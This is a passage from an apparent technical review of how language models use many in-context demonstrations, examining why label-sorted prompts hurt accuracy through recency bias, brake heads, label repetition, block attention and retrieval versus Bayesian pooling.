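The experiments tested this by changing one part of a prompt and transferring the resulting internal signals into a run on the original prompt. When the two labels were swapped throughout a prompt, values from the label positions in Qwen's reader layers carried 86% of the effect on its answer. When one sentence was replaced with one from the other class, most of the effect came through the keys. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class changed almost nothing.

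The lookup depends on classes the model can already recognise. For instance, these models did not learn to sort words by whether they had an odd or even number of letters, however many demonstrations they were given. When the researchers wrote the missing class signal into the model by hand, accuracy on such tasks rose from 50% to 71%. They found no step that resembled fitting a rule to the demonstrations.

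The recency effect arises when the reader heads compare slots. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first slot to the last. Nats are natural-log units, so a rise of 0.85 gives the last slot about 2.3 times as much attention as the first, other things being equal. A single reader head favours the correct class by only 0.2 to 0.4 nats, so a demonstration's position can affect the head's attention more than whether the demonstration matches the query.

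The brake heads counteract this preference. Gao and Gao measured each model's margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. Removing 24 brake heads from Qwen raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but the model also began to favour whichever label came last. Removing 24 random heads raised the margin by 0.22 nats.

With the brakes in place, reordering twelve demonstrations left Qwen's average margin unchanged, but it moved the margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts. The average margin can therefore hide large effects of order, just as average accuracy can.

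The balance between readers and brakes may help explain why some models have a strong recency bias and others do not. In Llama, removing the 24 heads that looked most like brakes raised the margin by 1.90 nats. In SmolLM3, three heads produced most of the order effect. Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters all contained heads whose removal raised the margin, though the combined strength of these heads peaked at 4 billion. Mistral's brakes might be too weak to offset its readers, but that is a guess, since the researchers did not study Mistral.

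Gao and Gao did not test label-sorted order, so it is also unclear how well the brakes would work on a sorted prompt with many labels. With two labels, suppressing the most recent one is enough to cancel a preference for it. With 41 or 151 labels, readers that favour late slots would favour dozens of labels at once, and brakes that acted only on the final label would not cancel the preference for the others.

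### A worked example with twelve demonstrations

The measured ranges can illustrate how far position could tilt a reader's attention. Take twelve demonstrations, six for each of two classes. Suppose a reader gives each slot that matches the query 0.3 nats more than a slot that doesn't, and that its scores also rise in equal steps by 0.85 nats from the first slot to the last. The attention on slot *j* is then proportional to

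exp[0.3 × *match* + 0.85 × (*j* − 1)/11],

where *match* is 1 if the slot has the query's class and 0 otherwise. Adding up the six matching slots gives their share of the attention.

| Places of the six matching demonstrations | Share of slot attention |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 (sorted, query's class first) | 46% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 (alternating) | 56% |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 (alternating) | 59% |
| 7 to 12 (sorted, query's class last) | 68% |

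When the classes alternate, the matching demonstrations get about 57% of the attention on average. Sorting puts every demonstration of the later class six places after its counterpart in the earlier class, which gives it an advantage of 6 × 0.85/11, or 0.46 nats. This is more than the 0.3 nats a demonstration gains by matching the query's class, so when the query belongs to the earlier class, the wrong label gets more attention than the right one.

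The average share in the sorted prompt is still 57%, because one class gains as much as the other loses. But if the model always chose the label with the most attention, it would answer every query correctly in the alternating prompt and only half of them in the sorted one. A modest shift in attention can therefore cause a large loss of accuracy if it is enough to change the model's answers.

The outcome depends on the numbers chosen. With a recency gradient of 0.5 nats, the low end of the measured range, the matching group would still get 51% of the attention if it came first. With the original numbers and many equally large groups, any label in roughly the first 65% of a sorted prompt would get less attention than the last group.

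This simplified example leaves out the brakes, which roughly cancel the effect in Qwen at this length, and the attention sink (the start of the prompt, where heads put attention they don't use elsewhere). It also assumes that a single reader determines the answer.

### Why longer prompts are hard to predict

Gao and Gao also tried to predict how a reader's attention changes with the number of demonstrations. Their formula for the share of attention on matching slots is

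*m* = *n*e^*L* / [*n*e^*L* + (*N* − *n*) + *R*],

where *n* is the number of matching demonstrations, *N* is the total number, *L* is the head's preference for matching slots in nats, and *R* covers the sink and the rest of the prompt. They fitted *L* and *R* for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations in two to six classes. The result was within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and for 124 of 125 in Llama.

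The formula failed on prompts with 18 demonstrations, where it predicted too much attention on matching slots for over 90% of heads. The total attention on these slots stayed nearly the same as their number grew. One reader head put 18% of its attention on the matching slots when there were six and 19% when there were nine, so the share per slot fell from 3% to about 2%.

The formula has no term for order, so it gives the same result for a sorted and a shuffled prompt. But the nearly fixed total suggests that extra demonstrations would not make up for an early position. If the total is also nearly fixed in prompts with many labels, an early group of eight would receive little more attention than an early group of six, and a later group would keep its advantage.

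It is also unclear how the recency gradient changes with prompt length. A rise of 0.85 nats over twelve slots is about 0.08 nats per demonstration. At that rate, the gap between the first and last of 1,169 demonstrations would be 90 nats, and all but the last few dozen would have almost no effect on the prediction. The Llama-2 model that Bertsch and colleagues tested cannot have worked that way, because it still classified 58.7% of Clinic-150 requests correctly after sorting. Its gradient per demonstration must be much smaller, if it has one at all.

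Fine-tuning did not clarify where the brakes come from. Gao and Gao expected that training Qwen on many-shot prompts would strengthen them, because recency bias lowers accuracy on such prompts. They trained one copy on many-shot prompts and another on few-shot prompts, for 400 steps each. Removing the brakes afterwards raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the many-shot copy and 1.44 nats in the few-shot copy, about the same as before training. Both copies came to depend about three times as much on their readers. Short training on long prompts therefore may not remove a recency bias.

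### Could the model be learning that labels repeat?

A model could also favour the last label because it has picked up a pattern in the prompt. In the longest sorted Clinic-150 prompt, guessing that each label repeats the previous one would be right about 87% of the time.

A model that applied the rule literally would start with a probability of 87% for the last label and split the other 13% among 150 labels, giving each less than 0.1%. For the correct label to become as probable as the last one, the evidence in the request would have to favour it by a factor of about 1,000.

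The full pattern is even more misleading, because a label never appears again once its group ends. A model that also learned this would rule out the label of every finished group, which by the end of the 1,169 demonstrations would leave almost no label except the last one.

Models respond to repetition among labels. Gao and Gao found an internal signal, which they call a gate, that tracks whether any label appears more than once in the prompt. Without a repeat, the reader heads attend mostly to the attention sink and copy almost nothing. Qwen found the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

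They also trained small models from scratch to see when such a gate develops. The gate appeared only when, in prompts without repeats, looking up a label never gave the right answer. Training can therefore teach a model to use a regularity in the labels if this improves its predictions. But the presence of repeated labels alone cannot explain the loss from sorting, because shuffled and sorted prompts contain the same repeats. The model would also have to detect that the repeats are next to each other. Related work includes *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) and *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023).

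Recency bias and learned repetition both increase the number of answers with the last label, but they should produce different errors in other respects.

| Test | Recency bias | Learned repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by position in a sorted prompt | Rises gradually towards the end | Similar for all groups except the last |
| Wrong answers in a sorted prompt | Various labels from the last groups | Mostly the last label |
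| Last group left in place, all earlier demonstrations shuffled | Last label still favoured | Preference for the last label much weaker |
| Labels in a fixed rotation (A, B, C, A, B, C) | Favours C | Favours A, the next in the rotation |

The rotation is the clearest test because the two explanations predict different labels. In a rotation of many labels, the next label in the sequence is the one the model saw least recently, so recency bias should make it the least likely answer.

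The existing results don't settle whether the model favours recent labels or expects labels to repeat. Most of the SST-2 findings fit both explanations. In the prompt with three positive reviews followed by a negative one, two of the three neighbouring pairs had matching labels, so a model that expected repetition would also answer "negative". The LAMA result fits recency bias better, because GPT-3 overused the third answer nearly as much as the fourth.

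On TacRED, always answering with the last label would score about 2.4, not far below Mistral's 5.1 and InternLM2's 4.8. Those two models may have repeated the last label most of the time, or chosen among the last few. The flat profiles of GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro fit learned repetition better than recency bias. If a model repeated the last label on a quarter of all queries, every other label would lose about a quarter of its accuracy, regardless of where its group appeared in the prompt. But a flat loss could also have a cause unrelated to the last label, such as weaker internal representations of grouped demonstrations.

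On Clinic-150, the Llama-2 model can't have followed the repetition rule on most queries. It answered 58.7% of them correctly with sorted demonstrations, so even if every wrong answer was the last label, at most about 42% of its answers could have been that label.

If the original predictions still exist, counting how often each label appears among the wrong answers would help separate learned repetition from recency bias without new experiments. If most of GPT-4-turbo's mistakes on the sorted TacRED prompt were the final label, that would suggest learned repetition. If they were spread over the labels in the last ten groups, recency bias would be the better explanation. If they were spread over labels from the whole prompt, neither would explain the model's 20-point loss.

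## Does a demonstration need neighbours with other labels?

Nearby demonstrations with other labels may help, but the experiments so far don't show that sorting hurts performance by removing them. To explain the 25.7-point loss from sorting on Clinic-150, Bertsch and colleagues proposed that a demonstration is more useful to the model when demonstrations with different labels contextualise it, and that this works well only over short distances. Sorting surrounds each demonstration with others that share its label, which would make the model's internal representation of it less informative.

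Under this explanation, sorting would weaken the demonstrations in every group, even if the model preferred no label. That fits the flat position profiles of GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro on TacRED. The harm would occur before the model reaches the query, perhaps where attention heads copy a sentence's class to its label.

### Nearby labels in sorted and shuffled prompts

The explanation depends on demonstrations being influenced mainly by others nearby. With causal attention, a demonstration halfway through the sorted Clinic-150 prompt can attend to about 76 labels, which should provide plenty of contrast if distance didn't matter.

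The result is very different when only nearby labels are counted. If the prompt again has 1,169 demonstrations and 151 equally likely labels, a run of *w* shuffled demonstrations covers 151 × [1 − (150/151)^*w*] labels on average. In sorted order, about 12.8% of the gaps between demonstrations are boundaries between label groups, so a run of the same length covers an average of only 1 + 0.128 × (*w* − 1) labels.

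| Number of demonstrations just before a given one | 10 | 50 | 199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different labels among them, shuffled | 9.7 | 43 | 111 |
| Different labels among them, sorted | 2.2 | 7 | 26 |
| How many share the given demonstration's label, shuffled | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| How many share the given demonstration's label, sorted | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When demonstrations are sorted by label, each one still has neighbours with other labels, but there is much less variety among those labels. Of the 50 demonstrations before it, about 46 have a different label, and these come from six or seven labels, compared with more than 40 in shuffled order. The nearest earlier demonstration with a different label is on average five places back, or about 110 tokens.

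For the explanation to work, then, either a demonstration needs many different labels nearby or useful contextualisation reaches back only a few demonstrations.

A need for variety alone does not easily explain the TacRED results. In the prompt with one demonstration per label, each demonstration follows an average of 20 different labels. The average is almost the same in the sorted prompt with three per label, and it is still 14 if only the previous 50 demonstrations count. Yet GPT-4-turbo scored 15 points lower on the sorted prompt. The prompts differ much more in the five demonstrations just before each one, which have five different labels in the first prompt but only two or three in the sorted one.

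### How block attention works

Bertsch and colleagues tested how much contextualisation demonstrations need by restricting it with an attention mask, a method known as block attention.

1. The researchers divide the prompt into consecutive blocks of *b* demonstrations.
2. Each demonstration attends to the earlier demonstrations in its own block.
3. It also attends to the first block of the prompt, called the sink block, and to the two blocks just before its own, called local blocks.
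4. The mask removes its attention to all other demonstrations.
5. The query attends to every demonstration in the prompt.

The text, the order of the demonstrations and their position numbers all stay the same. With blocks of 50, the last demonstration in a block can attend to 199 others: 50 in the sink block, 100 in the local blocks and 49 in its own. For any block size *b*, the total is 4*b* − 1, so the available context is much larger than one block.

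On Banking-77, the 32,000-token Llama-2 recovered 95% of its normal accuracy with blocks of 50 demonstrations. The other datasets needed blocks of a similar size. With blocks of fewer than 10, accuracy was close to zero. Bertsch and colleagues concluded that a demonstration needs some nearby context but gains little from attending to distant demonstrations.

Later work supports the conclusion that demonstrations do not need most long-range attention. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (Xiao, Li et al., 2025) used the same mask to reduce the computation needed for long prompts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 90% on Clinic-150 with a pool of 3,000 demonstrations when each query attended to only 30% of the blocks, compared with 92% with ordinary attention. However, the two studies share three authors, so this is not a fully independent replication.

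These experiments used randomly ordered demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues report no results for block attention on a label-sorted prompt, so they measured the effects of restricting context and sorting separately. The argument connecting the two effects is that small blocks and sorted prompts both give demonstrations fewer nearby examples with other labels.

### What the masks show about labels

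Both groups also removed parts of the mask to see which were necessary. The table gives accuracy in per cent with blocks of 50. The first column of scores comes from Bertsch and colleagues, who used the 80,000-token Llama-2. The other columns come from Xiao and colleagues, who used the 32,000-token version.

| Blocks that a demonstration can attend to | Most other demonstrations it can attend to | Banking-77, 500 demonstrations | Banking-77, 800 | Clinic-150, 1,000 | TREC, 1,050 |
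|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier ones | All earlier ones | 80.0 | 81 | 85 | 93 |
| Sink, two local and its own | 199 | 77.5 | 80 | 80 | 91 |
| Sink, one local and its own | 149 | 75.1 | – | – | – |
| Sink and its own | 99 | 62.2 | 34 | 33 | 24 |
| One local and its own | 99 | 51.2 | – | – | – |
| Its own only | 49 | 18.7 | 2 | 2 | 21 |

Accuracy rises as demonstrations gain access to more neighbours, which is consistent with the idea that they need contrasting labels. But the sink block both contains 50 demonstrations with mixed labels and serves as the attention sink, and the experiment can't separate the possible benefits of the two.

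Neither possible benefit of the sink block supports the proposed explanation of why sorting hurts performance. If the block helps because of its labels, then contextualisation works over long distances, and the distant labels in a sorted prompt should help too. If it helps by absorbing unused attention, its effect is not evidence about labels.

The comparison between the sink block and a single local block points to the same conclusion. Accuracy was 11 points higher with the sink block, although each block gives a demonstration access to up to 99 others, which should cover equally many labels in a shuffled prompt. If contextualisation worked best over short distances, the local block should have helped more, because it is closer.

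TREC gives the clearest evidence that the masks do something other than remove contrasting labels. It has only six labels, one of them rare, so a random block of 50 demonstrations almost always contains the five common ones. When demonstrations could attend only to the sink block and their own block, the model scored 24%, even though all the common labels were already available. Allowing attention to two local blocks raised the score to 91% without adding any new common labels.

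A shortage of neighbours can't explain the 24% either. The same 32,000-token Llama-2 reached at least 88% on TREC with 100 shuffled demonstrations and ordinary attention, even though no demonstration could attend to more than 99 others. The masked prompt included ten times as many demonstrations and gave them at least as much context.

The tests with very small blocks have a similar problem. On Banking-77, Bertsch and colleagues found that with blocks of fewer than 10 demonstrations, a prompt of many blocks did worse than a prompt of one block. They attribute this to poorly contextualised demonstrations. But with blocks of five, a demonstration can attend to at most four others in the one-block prompt and up to 19 in the many-block prompt. The many-block prompt does worse even though it contains more demonstrations, each with at least as much context.

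Much of the damage must therefore arise when the query attends to many blocks that the model processed partly in isolation. Xiao and colleagues note that letting each demonstration attend only to a sink block and its own block works well for fewer than four blocks. Banking-77 scores fit this pattern, falling from 62.2% with 10 blocks to 34% with 16, although the two studies used different versions of Llama-2.

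### Processing parts of a prompt separately

Models are trained with ordinary causal attention, so a mask can fail simply because it produces internal states that never occurred in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*. They split the text before the query into pieces, had the model process each piece without access to the others, and then let the query attend to all of them. Unlike Bertsch and colleagues, they also gave the pieces overlapping position numbers.

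The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on the five classification datasets that Bertsch and colleagues used, and on tasks without labels. These are some of the results for prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

| Number of pieces | 1 (ordinary attention) | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 66.0% | 57.2% | 34.0% | 10.8% |
| Finding an item hidden in a long text, success rate | 99.5% | 81.6% | 2.2% | 0% |
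| Predicting ordinary text, perplexity (lower is better) | 5.35 | 6.16 | 7.97 | 10.46 |

Splitting the prompt into blocks hurt performance on all three kinds of task. Performance fell even faster on finding a hidden item than on classification, although finding an item doesn't depend on comparing labels. A low score with small blocks is therefore weak evidence that demonstrations need neighbours with other labels.

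Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the query, whose attention spread more evenly than usual over the separately processed pieces. They measured this as higher attention entropy. In the test on ordinary text, entropy correlated at about 0.95 with the loss in performance.

To test whether the correlation was causal, they also made the query's attention more selective. With 64 pieces, they let the query attend to only five in each layer. Classification accuracy rose from 10.8% to 36.0% while the demonstrations' representations stayed the same, so those representations already contained information that the query was not using. The remaining gap to 66.0% could be due to weaker contextualisation or to the query having far fewer demonstrations to use.

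Another remedy, adding a shared prefix that every piece could attend to, helped more than selective attention on the classification tasks. The prefix was a short instruction, but even line breaks worked in preliminary tests, so a sink does not need labels to help. *APE* (2025) also puts a shared prefix, sometimes just a few newline characters, before separately processed texts, and adjusts the sharpness of the attention to resemble that of ordinary processing.

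Some models can even classify when demonstrations cannot attend to one another. In *Structured Prompting*, Hao, Sun and colleagues (2022) divided demonstrations into random groups and processed each group separately, so that they could use more than a 2,048-token window would hold. They gave every group position numbers that placed it directly before the query. They also multiplied the attention weight of the query's own tokens by the number of groups, because these tokens otherwise received too little of the query's attention.

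This let a 13-billion-parameter model use 1,000 TREC demonstrations, which raised its accuracy from 81.4% with a single full window to 85.1%. When each group contained only one demonstration, the method worked well with a 1.3-billion-parameter model but not with the 13-billion-parameter one. Hao and colleagues suspect that larger models benefit more from earlier text. Their evidence is somewhat mixed, because the small model's accuracy also dropped sharply when the groups were cut to a quarter of the window. Still, a demonstration in a group of one has no neighbours, so the small model's success with such groups shows that at least some classification is possible without them.

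### Direct evidence from short prompts

Experiments with short prompts provide better evidence that contextualisation itself can matter. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information moves through Gemma-2 2B on five simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. They cut the connections between demonstrations by replacing the signals those connections carry with signals from prompts made of random words.

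Without those connections, the model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on the other two. The connections mostly carried information about the kind of input or answer the task involved, and sometimes about the task itself. Any specific words they carried from earlier demonstrations didn't affect the answer. For most tasks, connections from the previous demonstration alone were enough.

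If information about labels also passes mainly from one demonstration to the next, the explanation would have the very short range it needs. Sorting would then remove most of the contrast between labels, because 87% of neighbouring pairs in the sorted Clinic-150 prompt share a label. However, learning what kind of answer is valid would matter less on Clinic-150 than on these tasks, because Bertsch and colleagues restricted the output to valid labels.

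Contrast between demonstrations mattered much more when some of them were ambiguous. Bakalova and colleagues used verbs such as "put", whose past tense is the same as the present, so a demonstration could mean either "give the past tense" or "copy the word". With seven ambiguous demonstrations out of ten, the full model was 95% accurate. When the model had to process each demonstration separately before using them to answer the query, accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 93% under the same restriction on the standard version of the task.

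The researchers then changed the context of only the clear demonstrations, by replacing the signals from these demonstrations to the query with signals from a prompt in which every demonstration was clear. Accuracy dropped drastically, even though the new signals came from good demonstrations of the task. The clear demonstrations were therefore useful partly because the model had processed them alongside the ambiguous ones.

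This is the closest experimental parallel to the idea that a demonstration needs neighbours with other labels. A request about a card payment might likewise be more informative if the model has just processed similar requests with different labels. But the parallel is loose, because the ambiguity in that experiment was about which task to do, not which of 151 labels to choose, and the prompts had at most ten demonstrations.

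Contextualisation may also interact with recency bias. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the attention heads that carry task information to the query, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. It compared the normal model with a version whose demonstrations couldn't attend to one another. On tasks with no ambiguous demonstrations, these heads favoured recent demonstrations in both versions. With ten demonstrations, contextualisation moved the centre of the heads' attention 0.4 to 0.6 places towards the start of the prompt on nearly all of these tasks.

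In prompts where two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous, contextualisation concentrated the heads' attention on the clear ones. Wang and colleagues found that contextualisation improved the task information mainly by directing attention better, and that its changes to the content the heads copied had less consistent effects.

Poor contextualisation and recency bias could therefore be compatible explanations. If sorting weakens contextualisation, it might also strengthen the model's preference for recent demonstrations. However, Wang and colleagues did not test sorted prompts, and they used as many as 20 demonstrations on only two tasks.

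### Mixed and clustered blocks

Xiao and colleagues came closest to testing whether long prompts benefit from a mixture of labels within each block. They compared random blocks with blocks of similar texts, made by clustering demonstrations by shared words. In a third version, they swapped 10% of the demonstrations between clusters to add variety.

| Accuracy | Random blocks | Clustered blocks | Clustered, 10% swapped |
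|---|---|---|---|
| Banking-77 | 82.0% | 69.6% | 74.0% |
| Clinic-150 | 79.6% | 79.2% | 79.6% |
| NLU (68 labels) | 84.0% | 79.2% | 83.2% |
| TREC | 91.2% | 91.0% | 91.6% |
| TREC-fine (50 labels) | 76.6% | 69.2% | 76.4% |
| Average | 82.7% | 77.6% | 81.0% |

Clustering lowered accuracy by 5.0 points on average, and the swaps recovered about two thirds of that loss. (The printed average for clustered blocks is 76.4%, but the five scores average 77.6%.) Xiao and colleagues conclude that some diversity within a block helps. Demonstrations with similar wording often have the same label, so their result could mean that contrasting labels improve contextualisation.

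But clustering also changes which demonstrations the query can use. In this method, a search tool picks the 30% of blocks that best match the query, and the model uses only those. On Banking-77, this leaves about 240 demonstrations, which should cover about 74 of the 77 labels if they come from random blocks. If clusters followed the labels perfectly, the 240 demonstrations would cover only around 23 labels, and the model would have no demonstration of the correct label whenever the search missed the right cluster. Swapping a few demonstrations between clusters would reduce this problem as well.

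Clinic-150 is the only dataset with a measured sorting loss, and clustering had almost no effect on it. Perfect clusters of 50 would contain about eight labels each, similar to the seven in a run of 50 sorted demonstrations. If limited variety among neighbours caused most of the sorting loss, one might expect clustering to cause a noticeable drop too. But the actual clusters were probably more mixed, and the sink and local blocks supplied further labels, so the result casts doubt on this explanation without refuting it.

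### Separating context from order

The simplest missing experiment is to use block attention on a sorted prompt. If contextualisation works only over short distances, accuracy on Clinic-150 should stay near the 58.7% that Llama-2 reached with ordinary attention. A much lower score would suggest that demonstrations in a sorted prompt benefit from distant labels, although the unfamiliar attention mask could also be the cause.

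A more informative test would process the demonstrations in one order and present them to the query in another. Xiao and colleagues store each demonstration's keys and values so that the model can reuse them for many queries. They save the keys before adding position information, which lets them rearrange the keys and assign new positions.

One test would be to process the Clinic-150 demonstrations in shuffled order and then sort the stored keys and values by label. If sorting hurts because demonstrations lack neighbours with other labels, accuracy should stay near the shuffled prompt's 84.4%. If it hurts because the last demonstrations influence the prediction more, accuracy should fall towards 58.7%. Processing the demonstrations in sorted order and then shuffling the stored keys and values should give the opposite results.

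Rearranging stored demonstrations can itself lower accuracy. When Xiao and colleagues reversed the order of stored blocks, accuracy on Clinic-150 fell from 84.6% to 77.2%, compared with a fall from 86.8% to 85.4% when the model processed the reversed prompt afresh. The test would therefore need a control in which researchers move the stored demonstrations from one random order to another, but a sorting effect of more than 25 points should still be easy to see.

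## Does the loss show retrieval of similar examples instead of pooling?

The loss does not by itself show that the model retrieves similar examples instead of pooling. Bertsch and colleagues favour the retrieval account, in which the model answers by attending to the demonstrations most similar to the query, over the pooling account, in which it infers a rule from all the demonstrations together. In the simplest form of either account, the order of the demonstrations would not affect the model's answer, so the 25.7-point loss on Clinic-150 contradicts both. Experiments that add or remove similar demonstrations are more informative, and their results support retrieval on classification tasks with many labels.

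### Why neither account depends on order

Retrieval amounts to a weighted vote. For a query *q* and demonstrations with inputs *x*ᵢ and labels *y*ᵢ, the probability of label *y* is

*p*(*y* | *q*) = Σ *w*(*q*, *x*ᵢ) · 1[*y*ᵢ = *y*] / Σ *w*(*q*, *x*ᵢ).

The weight *w* is larger for inputs that resemble the query, and 1[*y*ᵢ = *y*] is 1 if the demonstration has label *y* and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression. Standard attention has the same form, as *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) explains. Its weight is exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *q* and *k* are vectors that represent the query and an earlier token, and *d* is the number of entries in each.

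Han and colleagues proposed this as an explanation of in-context learning in *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023). According to the summary in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, they showed that in-context predictions approach kernel regression as the number of examples grows. They also reconstructed a language model's predictions from its attention weights with high accuracy.

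Pooling is usually described as Bayesian updating. If θ is a possible rule for assigning labels and *D* is the set of demonstrations, then

*p*(θ | *D*) ∝ *p*(θ) × Π *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, θ).

The model multiplies each rule's prior probability *p*(θ) by the probability that the rule gives to each observed label. Its prediction for the query is the average of all the rules' predictions, weighted by these products.

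Sorting does not change the value of either formula, because sums and products are the same in any order.

For example, suppose that in the six-demonstration prompt from the first section, the query "put 20 dollars into my savings" gives a weight of 0.9 to the request to move 100 dollars, 0.5 to the request to send 50 dollars, and 0.05 to each of the other four. The vote for *transfer* is then 1.4/1.6, or 87.5%, in both the shuffled and the sorted columns.

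The rules "requests that mention dollars are transfers" and "requests that contain a number are transfers" can illustrate pooling. They disagree about only one demonstration, the question about rice after 3 days. If the dollar rule gives that question's correct label a probability of 0.9 and the number rule gives it 0.05, the odds favour the dollar rule by 18 to 1. The question is third in both columns, but the odds would be the same if it were first or last.

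Ordinary gradient descent is another form of pooling that ignores order. It computes the error on every demonstration, averages the gradients, and changes the model's parameters once per step:

Θ₁ = Θ₀ − η × (average gradient over all demonstrations),

where η sets the size of the step. An average is also the same in any order.

### Do language models learn without regard to order?

Several experiments had already shown that language models depart from these formulas. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that in-context learning cannot be equivalent to gradient descent on the full set of examples, because reordering the examples affects in-context learning but not gradient descent. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) describes this result as a discrepancy with full-batch gradient descent in particular,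 which does not rule out methods that process examples one after another.

Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent, which updates on part of the data at a time, and by Adam, a variant that adapts its step sizes. Both methods can depend on the order of the examples. They gave LLaMA-7B eight AG News demonstrations in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied, then fine-tuned it on the same examples with each method. In-context learning was significantly more sensitive to order than either method.

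The comparison may understate how sensitive sequential learning can be to order. In their main experiments, the researchers trained for 200 passes over the demonstrations, until the model converged. If they did the same in the order test, the repeated passes would have weakened the effect of any single order. A model processes its prompt only once, so a single pass would be a closer comparison.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the Bayesian version of pooling in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They start from exchangeability, which means that a sequence of observations has the same probability in any order. An exchangeable model must also satisfy the martingale property, which means that observations it generates itself don't change its predictions on average, because they contain no new information.

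For a coin with an unknown bias, the test works like this:

1. The model sees 50 real tosses, and the researchers record the probability it gives to heads.
2. It generates further tosses, each conditioned on the real tosses and its own earlier ones.
3. The researchers repeat this many times and check whether the average prediction for a later toss has drifted from the original one.
4. They compare the drift with the range that a true Bayesian model would produce by chance.

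Most models passed when they generated 25 tosses, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three biases tested. Violations were more frequent with 100 tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers from a normal distribution. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on a synthetic medical task written in words, where each patient had or lacked a symptom and a disease.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but they used small artificial datasets and never directly reordered labelled demonstrations. The sorting loss is a more direct refutation of exact Bayesian updating on the question of order, because the same demonstrations led to very different accuracies when shuffled and when sorted.

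A model can still be close to Bayesian without being exactly so. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured how much worse a model's predictions are than those of an exact Bayesian predictor. After 256 random symbols, Qwen2.5-7B lost only 0.020 bits per prediction with two possible symbols and 0.039 bits with four. (They mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the model's predictions to avoid probabilities near zero.)

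These results also provide some evidence for pooling. In a task with no inputs, every observation is equally similar to the query, so the retrieval formula returns the observed frequencies. Chlon and colleagues found that the model's predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to those frequencies, mainly in short sequences. Unlike a Bayesian predictor, a pure vote gives zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. But a vote combined with some prior knowledge would also avoid this problem.

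A model that is nearly Bayesian on average can still fail badly when its demonstrations are sorted. Chlon and colleagues prove that a small average loss limits how much predictions can differ between random orders. For a loss of 0.039 bits, the typical difference between two orders is at most about 23 percentage points. But random orders of a long sequence are almost never sorted, so a model could satisfy this limit despite large errors on the sorted one.

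Results from short classification prompts also conflict with pure retrieval. A simple vote among retrieved demonstrations would change with the choice of demonstrations but not with their order. On classification tasks, Li, Wang and colleagues found that changing the demonstrations affected accuracy only 9% more than reordering them. The difference was 46% on open-ended generation tasks.

### What would make sorting matter?

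Both accounts need an extra assumption to explain the loss. For example, a demonstration's influence may fall with its distance from the query. In the retrieval formula, this means multiplying each weight by γ^(*n* − *i*), where *i* is the demonstration's position, *n* is the number of demonstrations, and γ is slightly below 1. In the pooling formula, it means raising each probability *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, θ) to the power γ^(*n* − *i*).

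If γ were 0.998 (a value chosen only for illustration), shuffling the 1,169 Clinic-150 demonstrations would give each label, on average, as much influence as three demonstrations at the very end of the prompt. Sorting them by label would give the last label the influence of 7.7 such demonstrations, a label in the middle 2.4, and the first label 0.75.

The total influence is the same in both orders, but sorting spreads it unevenly, so about 60% of labels have less than in shuffled order. The position profile would therefore rise towards the end. Accuracy would probably fall overall, because extra evidence for a late label helps less once the model can recognise that label.

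If the model retrieves similar examples, its mistakes should depend on both similarity and position. The last label has ten times as much influence as the first, but this only matters when the query resembles the last label's demonstrations. Swapping the positions of two similar labels in the prompt should reverse which one the model mistakes for the other.

Rotary position encoding, a common way to mark token positions, is one reason to consider such a decay. Its inventors presented weaker interaction between more distant tokens as a useful property, according to *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025). That property doesn't establish that a trained model loses useful information at a constant rate.

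Sequential updating can also make a pooling model forget earlier demonstrations. Suppose the model learns a classifier by online gradient descent, the method that Ding and colleagues derived for causal attention. Each demonstration raises the score of its own label for similar inputs and lowers the scores of the others. Every label's score keeps getting raised throughout a shuffled prompt, but in a sorted prompt, a label's score is no longer raised after its group ends, and later groups keep lowering it. The position profile should therefore rise towards the end again.

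Another possibility is that a demonstration's representation depends on the demonstrations just before it. The weight in the retrieval formula would then be *w*(*q*, *k*ᵢ), where *k*ᵢ depends on both *x*ᵢ and those earlier demonstrations. If grouped demonstrations have less distinct representations, the query will match them less reliably. A pooling model would also do worse, because it would have to infer its rule from the same representations.

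The position profile would then be roughly flat. If representations depended on all earlier labels instead of just nearby ones, the profile would start low and rise, because demonstrations in the first group have only one label in their context and those in the last group have nearly all 151.

Finally, a Bayesian model can be sensitive to order even if it forgets nothing, as long as its prior allows order to matter. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that exchangeability is an assumption about how the data arise, not about the network. Ordinary text is not exchangeable, so a model trained on it could reasonably treat a long run of one label as evidence about the next label.

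| Added assumption | Effect on retrieval | Effect on pooling | Position profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence falls with distance | Late matches get more weight | Early evidence fades | Rises towards the end |
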